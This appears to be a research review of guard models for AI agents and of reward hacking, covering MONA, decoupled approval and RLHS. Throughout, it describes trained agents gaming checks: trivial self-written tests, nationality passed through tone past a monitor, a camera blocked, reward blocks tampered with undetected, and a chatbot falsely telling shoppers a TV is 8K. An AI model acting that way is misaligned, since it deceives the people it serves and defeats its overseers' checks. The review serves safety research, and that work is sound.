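GPT-4o caught every unsafe call in AgentDojo but also flagged 540 of the 868 safe ones, so an agent under its supervision would get little done. TS-Guard did best on ASB, but some of its training data also came from ASB, though from different domains. It wrongly flagged many calls on AgentHarm. These errors may be less serious than they look, because AgentHarm tests agents on harmful requests, where even a harmless search can be a step towards something the agent should have refused.

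Small rates of wrongful blocking add up over a task. If a guard wrongly stops 7% of safe calls and its errors are independent, a task with ten safe calls has about a 52% chance of at least one wrongful block, so it matters what happens after a block. Many guards end the task when they flag a call, but Mou and colleagues return the guard's analysis to the agent and let it choose another action. This cut harmful tool calls by 65% on average and raised the completion of legitimate tasks under prompt injection by about 10%.

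StepGuard's accuracy on the AgentDojo calls implies that it wrongly flags about 6% of safe ones. Zheng and colleagues reduced such errors by giving more weight during training to whichever class, safe or unsafe, the guard currently judged less accurately. This narrowed the accuracy gap between the two classes from 13 points to 8. When the guard supervised agents in two test environments, attacks succeeded 77.3% less often than without it, and the agents' success rate on their intended tasks fell by 2.8 points.

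Every check also delays the agent, which can't act until the verdict arrives. A guard that takes two seconds per check adds 40 seconds to a task with 20 calls. Mou and colleagues consider two earlier guards, ShieldAgent and AGrail, too slow to check each step because they use long chains of reasoning and verification. TS-Guard, a 7-billion-parameter model, produces its analysis and all three judgments in a single pass.

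### When no single action looks harmful

Harm can also build up over steps that each seem reasonable. Suppose a company requires approval for payments above $1,000, and an agent pays a $9,000 invoice in ten parts of $900. The first payment looks routine, and although the pattern may be visible by the fifth, four payments have already gone out. A guard that reads all the steps so far can stop the rest, while one that reads only the current call may approve all ten.

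Both StepGuard and TS-Guard read the history, so they could in principle detect such a pattern. But StepGuard's training includes few examples of one, because its data generator discards any plan that doesn't have exactly one action marked as the point where the danger begins. The ten payments have no obvious point of that kind. Labels from finished attempts could help, because they can record that a series of actions caused harm even when no single action did. A guard would then have to learn to predict the outcome of an unfinished series.

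Dantas and colleagues found that the guarantees of existing runtime checks cover only single steps or short sequences. They also describe a study of customer-service agents in which a guard blocked 94% of unsafe actions, yet in most settings the agents completed fewer than 5% of tasks both safely and correctly. When the guard blocked an action, the agents often found another unsafe route. Dantas and colleagues rate the certainty of this finding as very low because it comes from one study.

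## Which kind of judging gives an agent more to exploit?

If splitting a large payment into small ones earns reward in training, an agent may learn to do it. *MONA* (Farquhar, Varma and colleagues, 2025) divides reward hacking into two kinds. In single-step reward hacking, the agent takes one undesired action that gets a high reward. In multi-step reward hacking, it follows an undesired strategy over several steps, at least two of which are each necessary but not sufficient for the high total reward.

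Suppose the reading on a thermometer beside the table determines whether the mug counts as hot. An agent uses a single-step hack if it puts down a cold mug and persuades the judge that the mug is hot. It uses a multi-step hack if it leans the thermometer against a warm kettle and puts the cold mug down several steps later. Moving the thermometer earns nothing by itself, but putting down the cold mug would fail if the agent hadn't moved the thermometer.

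Multi-step hacks are usually harder to catch than single-step ones. There are far more sequences of actions than single actions, and early steps can corrupt the evidence used to judge later ones. A long sequence can also lead to situations that nobody understands. Farquhar and colleagues give the example of AlphaGo's Move 37, which looked like a blunder to top Go players but turned out to be brilliant. The rules of Go determine who won, but where the reward may be wrong, the overseer may be unable to tell whether a baffling strategy is a discovery or a hack.

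The timing of the verdict affects which hacks can benefit the agent. If the judge rules before an action runs, the agent can gain by making the action look good, but waiting for the consequences gives the agent time to tamper with the evidence.

### Rewarding one step at a time

MONA, from Google DeepMind, stands for Myopic Optimization with Non-myopic Approval. It changes what training maximises when it adjusts the choice of an action a_t in a state s_t:

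- Ordinary reinforcement learning: r(s_t, a_t) + E[γ r(s_{t+1}, a_{t+1}) + γ² r(s_{t+2}, a_{t+2}) + …]
- MONA: r_I(s_t, a_t) + r_A(s_t, a_t)

In the first line, an action gets credit for all the rewards that follow it, with later rewards discounted by γ. In the second, r_I is the immediate reward, which is often zero until the task ends, and r_A is the overseer's approval, an estimate of how much the action improves the prospects for the rest of the task. A MONA agent can still carry out long plans, but it learns them from the overseer's forecasts rather than from the rewards that later follow its actions.

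The overseer's approval must not depend on observing an action's results. Within that limit, the overseer may put as much effort as it likes into assessing the action, and could even commission a research project to do so.

Farquhar and colleagues prove a theorem about what an agent has an incentive to control under each kind of training. They draw a diagram with arrows from each action to the states and rewards it affects. The agent has an incentive to control something if a path leads from its action, through that thing, to a reward that training maximises. Such paths run through every later state and reward under ordinary reinforcement learning, but they stop at the current step's reward and approval under MONA. An agent trained with MONA therefore has no incentive to move the thermometer to get a later reward.

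The agent still has an incentive to influence the approval itself, for example by making a bad action look promising. The theorem is only about incentives, so an agent might move the thermometer by accident or because of a habit from earlier training.

### Ratings that an action cannot corrupt

The idea goes back to Paul Christiano's 2014 proposal for approval-directed agents, which take whichever action they expect an overseer to rate highest. *Avoiding Tampering Incentives in Deep RL via Decoupled Approval* (Uesato, Kumar and colleagues, 2020) studied what happens when the agent can tamper with the ratings.

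If an action is rated after it runs, it can alter its own rating. One safeguard is to describe the action to a person and collect their score before the agent acts, so the action can't corrupt the score. But a person would have to be available at every step, which Uesato and colleagues consider impractical.

With decoupled approval, the agent doesn't have to wait for a rating before it acts. At each step it draws two actions independently from its policy. It runs one and asks for a rating of the other, called the query. It learns only from that rating.

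Suppose an agent can pick up an apple, which deserves a rating of 1, or press a button, which deserves 0 but adds 10 points to the next rating. If the agent learns from ratings of the action it ran, the apple gets 1 and the button gets 10. With decoupled approval, the agent asks for a rating of an action chosen separately from the one it runs. If it presses the button half the time, it gets the extra points half the time, whichever action it asks about. The apple then averages 1 + 5 = 6 and the button 0 + 5 = 5, so the apple is still rated one point higher.

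The general proof works the same way. If d is the true rating of query k and c is the points added by tampering, the average update to the policy is:

E[(d + c) ∇log π(k | s)] = E[d ∇log π(k | s)] + E[c] × E[∇log π(k | s)]

The last factor is always zero, so the tampering drops out. This works only if the tampering adds the same amount for every query. Tampering that raised only the ratings of bad actions would not drop out.

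Uesato and colleagues tested this in a 3D world where an agent collects apples. The distance between two blocks records each rating, and the agent can push the blocks.

| Training | Episodes with tampering | Average true reward |
|---|---|---|
| Ordinary reinforcement learning | 78% | 1.0 |
| The same, with a penalty from a tampering detector | 84% | 1.2 |
| Approval, Q-learning | 26% | 9.5 |
| Decoupled approval, Q-learning | 12% | 11.9 |
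| Approval, policy gradient | 18% | 13.4 |
| Decoupled approval, policy gradient | 6% | 13.7 |
| Rewards the agent cannot touch | 6% | 14.8 |

Most of the improvement came from one-step approval. Agents trained with it tampered when they came across the blocks on their way to the apples, but they didn't go looking for them. Decoupling then removed much of the remaining tampering. The approval came from a network trained on the true rewards, so the test leaves out the mistakes a human overseer would make.

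The detector caught all tampering by an agent that had not trained against it. An agent that had trained against it learned to nudge the blocks a little at a time and tampered undetected in 46% of episodes.

### Three tests of MONA

Farquhar and colleagues compared MONA with ordinary reinforcement learning in three environments. Both methods received the same supervision at each step but differed in whether later rewards counted towards earlier actions.

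In the first environment, Gemini 1.5 Flash writes tests for a programming problem and then writes the code. Another model rates whether the tests are correct but isn't told to check whether they cover the problem. The code earns reward for passing the agent's own tests, minus a small penalty for length. With ordinary training, the agent learned to write easy tests. For a sorting problem, it wrote the same test ten times, using a list that was already sorted, and its code returned the list unchanged. The MONA agent wrote code that sorted the list. Across all the problems, it earned less of the measured reward but did better on hidden tests.

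MONA removes the reason for writing easy tests, but it doesn't by itself supply a reason for writing good ones. Filan (2025), interviewing David Lindner, who co-wrote *MONA*, pointed out that an easy test can be correct and so earn full marks. Lindner replied that the rating model probably gave thorough tests higher ratings, even though its instructions mentioned only correctness. The team did not try rewarding correctness alone. The same model also rated the ordinary agent, which still hacked, so any such bias wasn't enough to prevent hacking on its own, though MONA might have done less well without it.

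In the second environment, the agent reviews loan applications. It first rewrites each application without the applicant's nationality, then accepts or rejects it based on the rewritten text. A monitor penalises any mention of nationality in that text. Farquhar and colleagues built the data so that the rewarded decision matched the applicant's nationality in all cases and their cash flow in 70%. The rewarded decision earns +1 and the other earns −1, so the best average reward without using nationality is 0.7 − 0.3 = 0.4.

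The ordinary agent scored above 0.4 while hardly ever setting off the monitor. It had learned to signal nationality through tone. When a Welsh teacher and an English teacher had the same finances, it described the Welsh teacher's application favourably and the English teacher's critically. Changing only the nationality on an application greatly reduced this agent's reward but did not affect the reward of the MONA agent, which scored about 0.4.

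In one run, the researchers accidentally reversed the monitor's penalty, so it rewarded mentions of nationality. The ordinary agent still used tone. The researchers think the model was already disinclined to mention nationality before training. The experiment therefore shows that an agent can learn to use a hidden channel between two steps through ordinary training, but it doesn't show that the monitor caused the agent to hide it.

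The third environment, Camera Dropbox, is a small grid with two boxes and a hole. Each box pushed into the hole adds 1 to the agent's reward, and each step subtracts 0.01. The designer wants only one box in the hole, and a camera ends the episode when it detects a box going in. An agent can block the camera with a box and then push both boxes into the hole.

Suppose the intended route takes 6 steps and the hack takes 15. The intended route earns 1 − 0.06 = 0.94 and the hack earns 2 − 0.15 = 1.85, so ordinary training favours the hack. MONA's approval here is the value of the next position to a policy that pushes in one box as intended. A position n steps from finishing is worth 1 − 0.01n. From 6 steps away, a move towards the hole scores −0.01 + 0.95 = 0.94. A move towards blocking the camera leaves 7 steps and scores −0.01 + 0.93 = 0.92. The camera move scores lower because its score doesn't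 include the later reward for a second box.

As expected, the MONA agent pushed in one box and the ordinary agent blocked the camera. MONA also trained this behavior out of an agent that always blocked the camera at the start. This matters because, in the first test, MONA might have worked just by keeping the agent from ever discovering the hack.

Farquhar and colleagues also tried settings between the two methods, in which training looks a fixed number of steps ahead. Looking further ahead made hacking more common but helped the agent finish the task when the approval was noisy. When the agent needed more boxes to block the camera, training could look further ahead before this hack appeared. A designer who doesn't know of a hack can't know how many steps it takes, so this result gives little guidance on choosing a safe setting.

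### When the label brings the outcome back

In a further test on the loan task, Farquhar and colleagues changed only the source of the approval. A frozen model read the agent's rewritten application and decided on the loan, and the reward for that decision served as the approval for the rewrite. Training still optimised one step at a time and did not reward the agent's first step for its own later decision. The hack still returned, because the agent learned which tone led the frozen model to the rewarded decision and so passed on the applicant's nationality again.

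Optimising one step at a time is therefore not enough if the step's label already depends on the outcome. Monte Carlo labelling also has this problem, because it scores a step by the share of continuations from it that pass the final check. If an agent leans the thermometer against the kettle, and seven of ten continuations then pass the temperature check with a cold mug, that step gets a label of 0.7. Farquhar and colleagues note that their rule against using observed consequences excludes several existing ways of generating step labels automatically.

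They list six ways to produce an approval, roughly from the safest to the least safe:

| How the overseer rates the action | Main drawback |
|---|---|
| Predicts whether it would help the overseer finish the task | Rejects good actions that the overseer couldn't build on |
| Predicts how useful it will be if the agent carries on | The overseer may misjudge the action |
| Asks a better forecaster, such as a prediction market | The forecaster may foresee that a hack will pay |
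| Finishes the task and uses the resulting score | The agent can nudge the overseer into completing a hack |
| Lets the agent finish in a simulator | Rewards any hack that works in the simulator |
| Lets the agent finish for real and calculates credit | Recreates ordinary reinforcement learning |

The main experiments with language models used the second method, and the frozen-model test shows what can go wrong with the fourth.

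The prediction market shows that hiding an action's real consequences from the judge is not always enough. Traders might notice the coded nationality and correctly forecast a high reward for the agent, without saying that the reward would be undeserved. A very accurate forecast of the measured reward has much the same effect as the reward itself. The judge has to estimate whether the action helps with what the designer wants, which may differ from whether it will score well.

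### What MONA costs

An agent trained with MONA will generally earn less measured reward than one trained on everything that follows an action. It won't learn strategies that the overseer can't understand, whether harmful or brilliant, and Farquhar and colleagues doubt that it could learn a move like AlphaGo's Move 37. It can still do better than copying an expert. If the approval for each action equals the expert's true expected reward after that action, choosing the action with the highest approval does at least as well as the expert on average.

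MONA also doesn't prevent hacks that fit into one step. In the programming environment, an agent can write code that checks for each expected input and prints the matching answer. This happened in some runs, and the penalty for long code was meant to prevent it. Each step therefore has to be small enough for the overseer to judge, which is harder if a single action can be an entire program.

In January 2025, Farquhar and colleagues advised against using MONA on the systems of the time. They thought monitoring and repairs could still handle those systems, but expected this to change once overseers could no longer detect important hacks. They also warned against using a monitor's verdict as a reward in ordinary training, since the agent may learn to evade the monitor, as the apple-collecting agent did.

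The approval in Camera Dropbox came from a perfect model of the intended behaviour, which real overseers don't have. In *Extending MONA in Camera Dropbox*, Heath (2026) replaced that model with a learned one. Heath first checked the original result using the data released with *MONA*. In that data, the ordinary agent hacked in 91.5% of cases and did as intended in 7.7%, while the MONA agent never hacked and did as intended in 99.9%. The check confirmed the published figures but didn't involve fully retraining the agents.

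Heath's learned approval uses two classifiers trained on sampled attempts. One estimates the chance that an action belongs to intended behaviour, the other the chance that it belongs to a hack, and the approval is the first estimate minus the second. The best agent trained this way never hacked, but it behaved as intended only 11.9% of the time. It had trained for 1,536 steps, compared with about a million in the original, and most settings had only one run. An agent that rarely gets anything done has little chance to hack, as Heath acknowledges, so the result is weak evidence about whether learned approval is safe.

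Another problem is that the second classifier needs examples of hacks to learn from, and an overseer who can't recognise a hack can't supply them. MONA is meant for that situation.

### When approval rewards a pleasant answer

*RLHS* (Liang, Hu and colleagues, 2025), published the same month, recommends almost the opposite. It studies reinforcement learning from human feedback, which trains a chatbot using people's ratings of its answers. Someone who rates advice on the spot has to guess how things will turn out, and the advice can influence that guess. For example, a shopper who wants an 8K television will be pleased if the chatbot falsely says that a particular set is 8K, and will learn only later that it isn't.

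Their method, reinforcement learning from hindsight simulation, lets a world model play out the purchase before the evaluator gives a rating. The theory compares two expected values of the user's utility U, which measures how well things really turn out for the user:

- foresight value = E[U], given what the evaluator believes after the conversation
- hindsight value = E[U], given what the world model predicts about the state of the world

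The chatbot can raise the foresight value by changing the evaluator's beliefs, but this doesn't raise the hindsight value as long as the world model doesn't rely on the conversation for its facts. The chatbot's words can still influence what the user buys, but they don't change whether the television has 8K resolution. Errors in the simulation don't give the chatbot a reason to lie, provided they don't depend on what the chatbot says.

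A theorem in the paper deals with how far ahead the evaluator needs to see. If rewards lie between r_min and r_max and the evaluator sees N steps of the outcome, everything after that can change the comparison between two outcomes by at most:

γ^(N+1) × (r_max − r_min) / (1 − γ)

With γ = 0.9 and a reward range of 1, this is about 3.1 after 10 steps and 0.05 after 50. An evaluator who sees enough steps therefore has preferences close to those of someone who sees the whole outcome. The theorem doesn't cover an agent that acts to make the outcome look better than it is.

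In the experiments, a chatbot advises a shopper who needs a particular feature. Utility is −1 if the purchase lacks the feature and 0 if the shopper buys nothing. Otherwise it is the lowest price of a suitable product divided by the price paid. A larger language model, Llama-3.1-70B, played the shopper and supplied the ratings for training. These are the results for Llama-2-7B trained with PPO, with satisfaction on a scale from −1 to 1:

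| When the rating comes | Satisfaction | True utility |
|---|---|---|
| Right after the conversation | 0.97 | −0.71 |
| After an outcome simulated by the 70B model | 0.41 | 0.18 |
| After an outcome simulated by the chatbot's own model | 0.49 | 0.12 |

When the chatbot was trained on immediate ratings, satisfaction rose while utility fell. The chatbot's own model simulated outcomes less accurately than the larger model but helped the shopper almost as much. This supports the argument that keeping the facts beyond the chatbot's influence matters more than simulating outcomes perfectly.

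Liang and colleagues then had 200 people shop with one of two versions of Llama-3-8B. Each participant rated the chatbot before and after learning whether their purchase had the required feature.

| Measure | Trained on immediate ratings | Trained on simulated hindsight |
|---|---|---|
| Rating before the outcome (1 to 5) | 3.74 | 3.69 |
| Rating after the outcome (1 to 5) | 2.65 | 3.71 |
| True utility | −0.16 | 0.43 |
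| Regretted the decision | 64% | 23% |

Before they knew the outcome, people liked the two chatbots equally, so their immediate ratings would not have revealed which one was misleading them. The difference in utility is large for a study of this size, but the study covered only ten shopping scenarios and the chatbots' replies were written in advance. Both chatbots had learned from a simulated shopper, so the study tests their effect on people but does not test training with real people's hindsight.

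### How far do the two recommendations conflict?

Farquhar and colleagues reply to *RLHS* in their paper that pleasing the user is a single-step hack, which MONA was never meant to stop. They point to the loan task with the frozen model as an example of what judging by hindsight can allow. For future superhuman systems, they think it is safer to judge by foresight and deal with single-step hacks in other ways, such as with tools that help people assess work they couldn't assess alone. No experiment has compared the two methods on the same task, so their preference rests on a judgement about which danger will matter more.

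*MONA* and *RLHS* agree on more than their advice suggests. Under the theorem in *MONA*, the agent still has an incentive to influence its approval, and *RLHS* shows what can happen when an agent does so. The shopping experiments in *RLHS* don't test the multi-step tampering that MONA is designed to prevent, because the chatbot earns its reward for a single conversation and takes no further action that could alter the evidence.

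The two settings also differ in whether the agent can influence the information used in hindsight. The chatbot can't change the product table that lists the television's features, but the agent in the loan task can shape the outcome, because it comes from a model that takes the agent's own text as input. Agents that act in an environment are often closer to the loan task, because they can edit the files, messages and readings that a judge will later consult.

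Judging after the task is finished can also catch multi-step hacks when part of the outcome is beyond the agent's control. In the programming environment, hidden tests would have exposed the code that returned a list unchanged. Farquhar and colleagues used such tests only to measure the agents, because the experiment was meant to represent tasks that have no trustworthy check.

There is a real conflict when a judge must choose between a forecast, which the agent can influence with words, and an outcome, which it can influence with actions. An agent that writes tests could make them look thorough while covering little, which could impress a judge that forecasts the result and also satisfy one that waits to see whether the code passes, so both kinds of judge can be exploited.

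Foresight may not rule out every multi-step hack. In the interview, Filan describes an objection that Richard Ngo raised in 2020. Suppose an AI system writes a book one paragraph at a time, and the overseer decides whether to approve each paragraph by imagining the finished book. If the overseer would like the book without noticing that it is propaganda, they can end up approving every paragraph that leads to it. The imagined book then determines the AI's reward, as the real outcome does in ordinary training.

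In the same interview, Lindner argues that a harmful plan would have to look at least as good to the overseer as an honest one. He accepts that a superhuman system might produce such a plan, but he expects most harmful plans to look strange. Ngo's objection applies when an overseer makes the same mistake at every step, which MONA does not protect against.

### Two ways for a later reward to reach an earlier action

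A later reward can count toward an earlier action either because training passes the reward back or because the action's label already includes it. The table sorts some of the methods by which of these they allow.

| | Training does not pass later rewards back | Training passes later rewards back |
|---|---|---|
| **Label does not depend on the action's consequences** | MONA, decoupled approval, PRO-CUA | Ordinary reinforcement learning in the MONA experiments, JEV's short view plus outcome rewards |
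| **Label depends on the action's consequences** | Approval from a frozen model, Monte Carlo labels used for one-step training, *SEAgent*, RLHS | Outcome rewards alone, JEV's long view plus outcome rewards, HCAPO, MISE |

In the top right, a careful judge of single steps can't prevent a multi-step hack, because the outcome reward still gives credit to the steps that set it up. The agent that wrote easy tests was in this position. JEV's short view doesn't prevent such hacks either, because its scores were added to an outcome reward during training.

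In the bottom-left cell, training uses one step at a time, but the step's label can still depend on the outcome. In *SEAgent*, moving the thermometer gets a positive label if the judge considers the attempt successful and doesn't notice the tampering. A judge that does notice can mark the move as the first error, so the method's safety depends on detection. RLHS belongs in the same cell but gives the agent less to exploit, because the chatbot can't alter the facts that decide the outcome.

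Methods in the bottom right leave both routes open, and better credit assignment may make matters worse. Suppose the agent moves the thermometer in 10% of its attempts, but in 20% of those that pass the check. Moving the thermometer then has a hindsight ratio of 2, the same as going to the microwave in the earlier example. A method that measured this ratio accurately would identify the hack's decisive step and reinforce it. Seeing the consequences doesn't stop single-step hacks either, as the agent that kept checking its inventory showed.

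A scorer trained on finished attempts is harder to classify. Choudhury's AgentPRM scores an action before it runs, as a MONA overseer does, but it learned its scores from how earlier attempts ended, so they are Monte Carlo labels in another form. If moving the thermometer was rewarded in those attempts, the scorer will tend to rate it highly next time. Each round of new attempts can then raise the scores for a hack, and training on those scores can lead the agent to use it more.

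PRO-CUA is the closest of the web-agent methods to MONA, because its judge scores actions that never run and each update concerns one step. Training compares each candidate action only with others at the same point in the task, so an action gets no credit for leading to a screen where the judge is easier to fool. The resemblance to MONA is an inference from the two designs, as He et al. present PRO-CUA as a remedy for scarce and unrepresentative training data.

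If the inference is right, PRO-CUA gives an agent little incentive to prepare a hack several steps ahead, but a strong incentive to propose actions that look better to the judge than they are. Asking the agent to justify each proposal could strengthen that incentive, since Farquhar and colleagues warn that such explanations can make single-step hacking more likely. The published results measure only how many tasks the agents finished, so they can't confirm either effect. Confirming them would require websites with a known multi-step hack and a second agent trained on the same judge's scores, with later rewards passed back to earlier actions.
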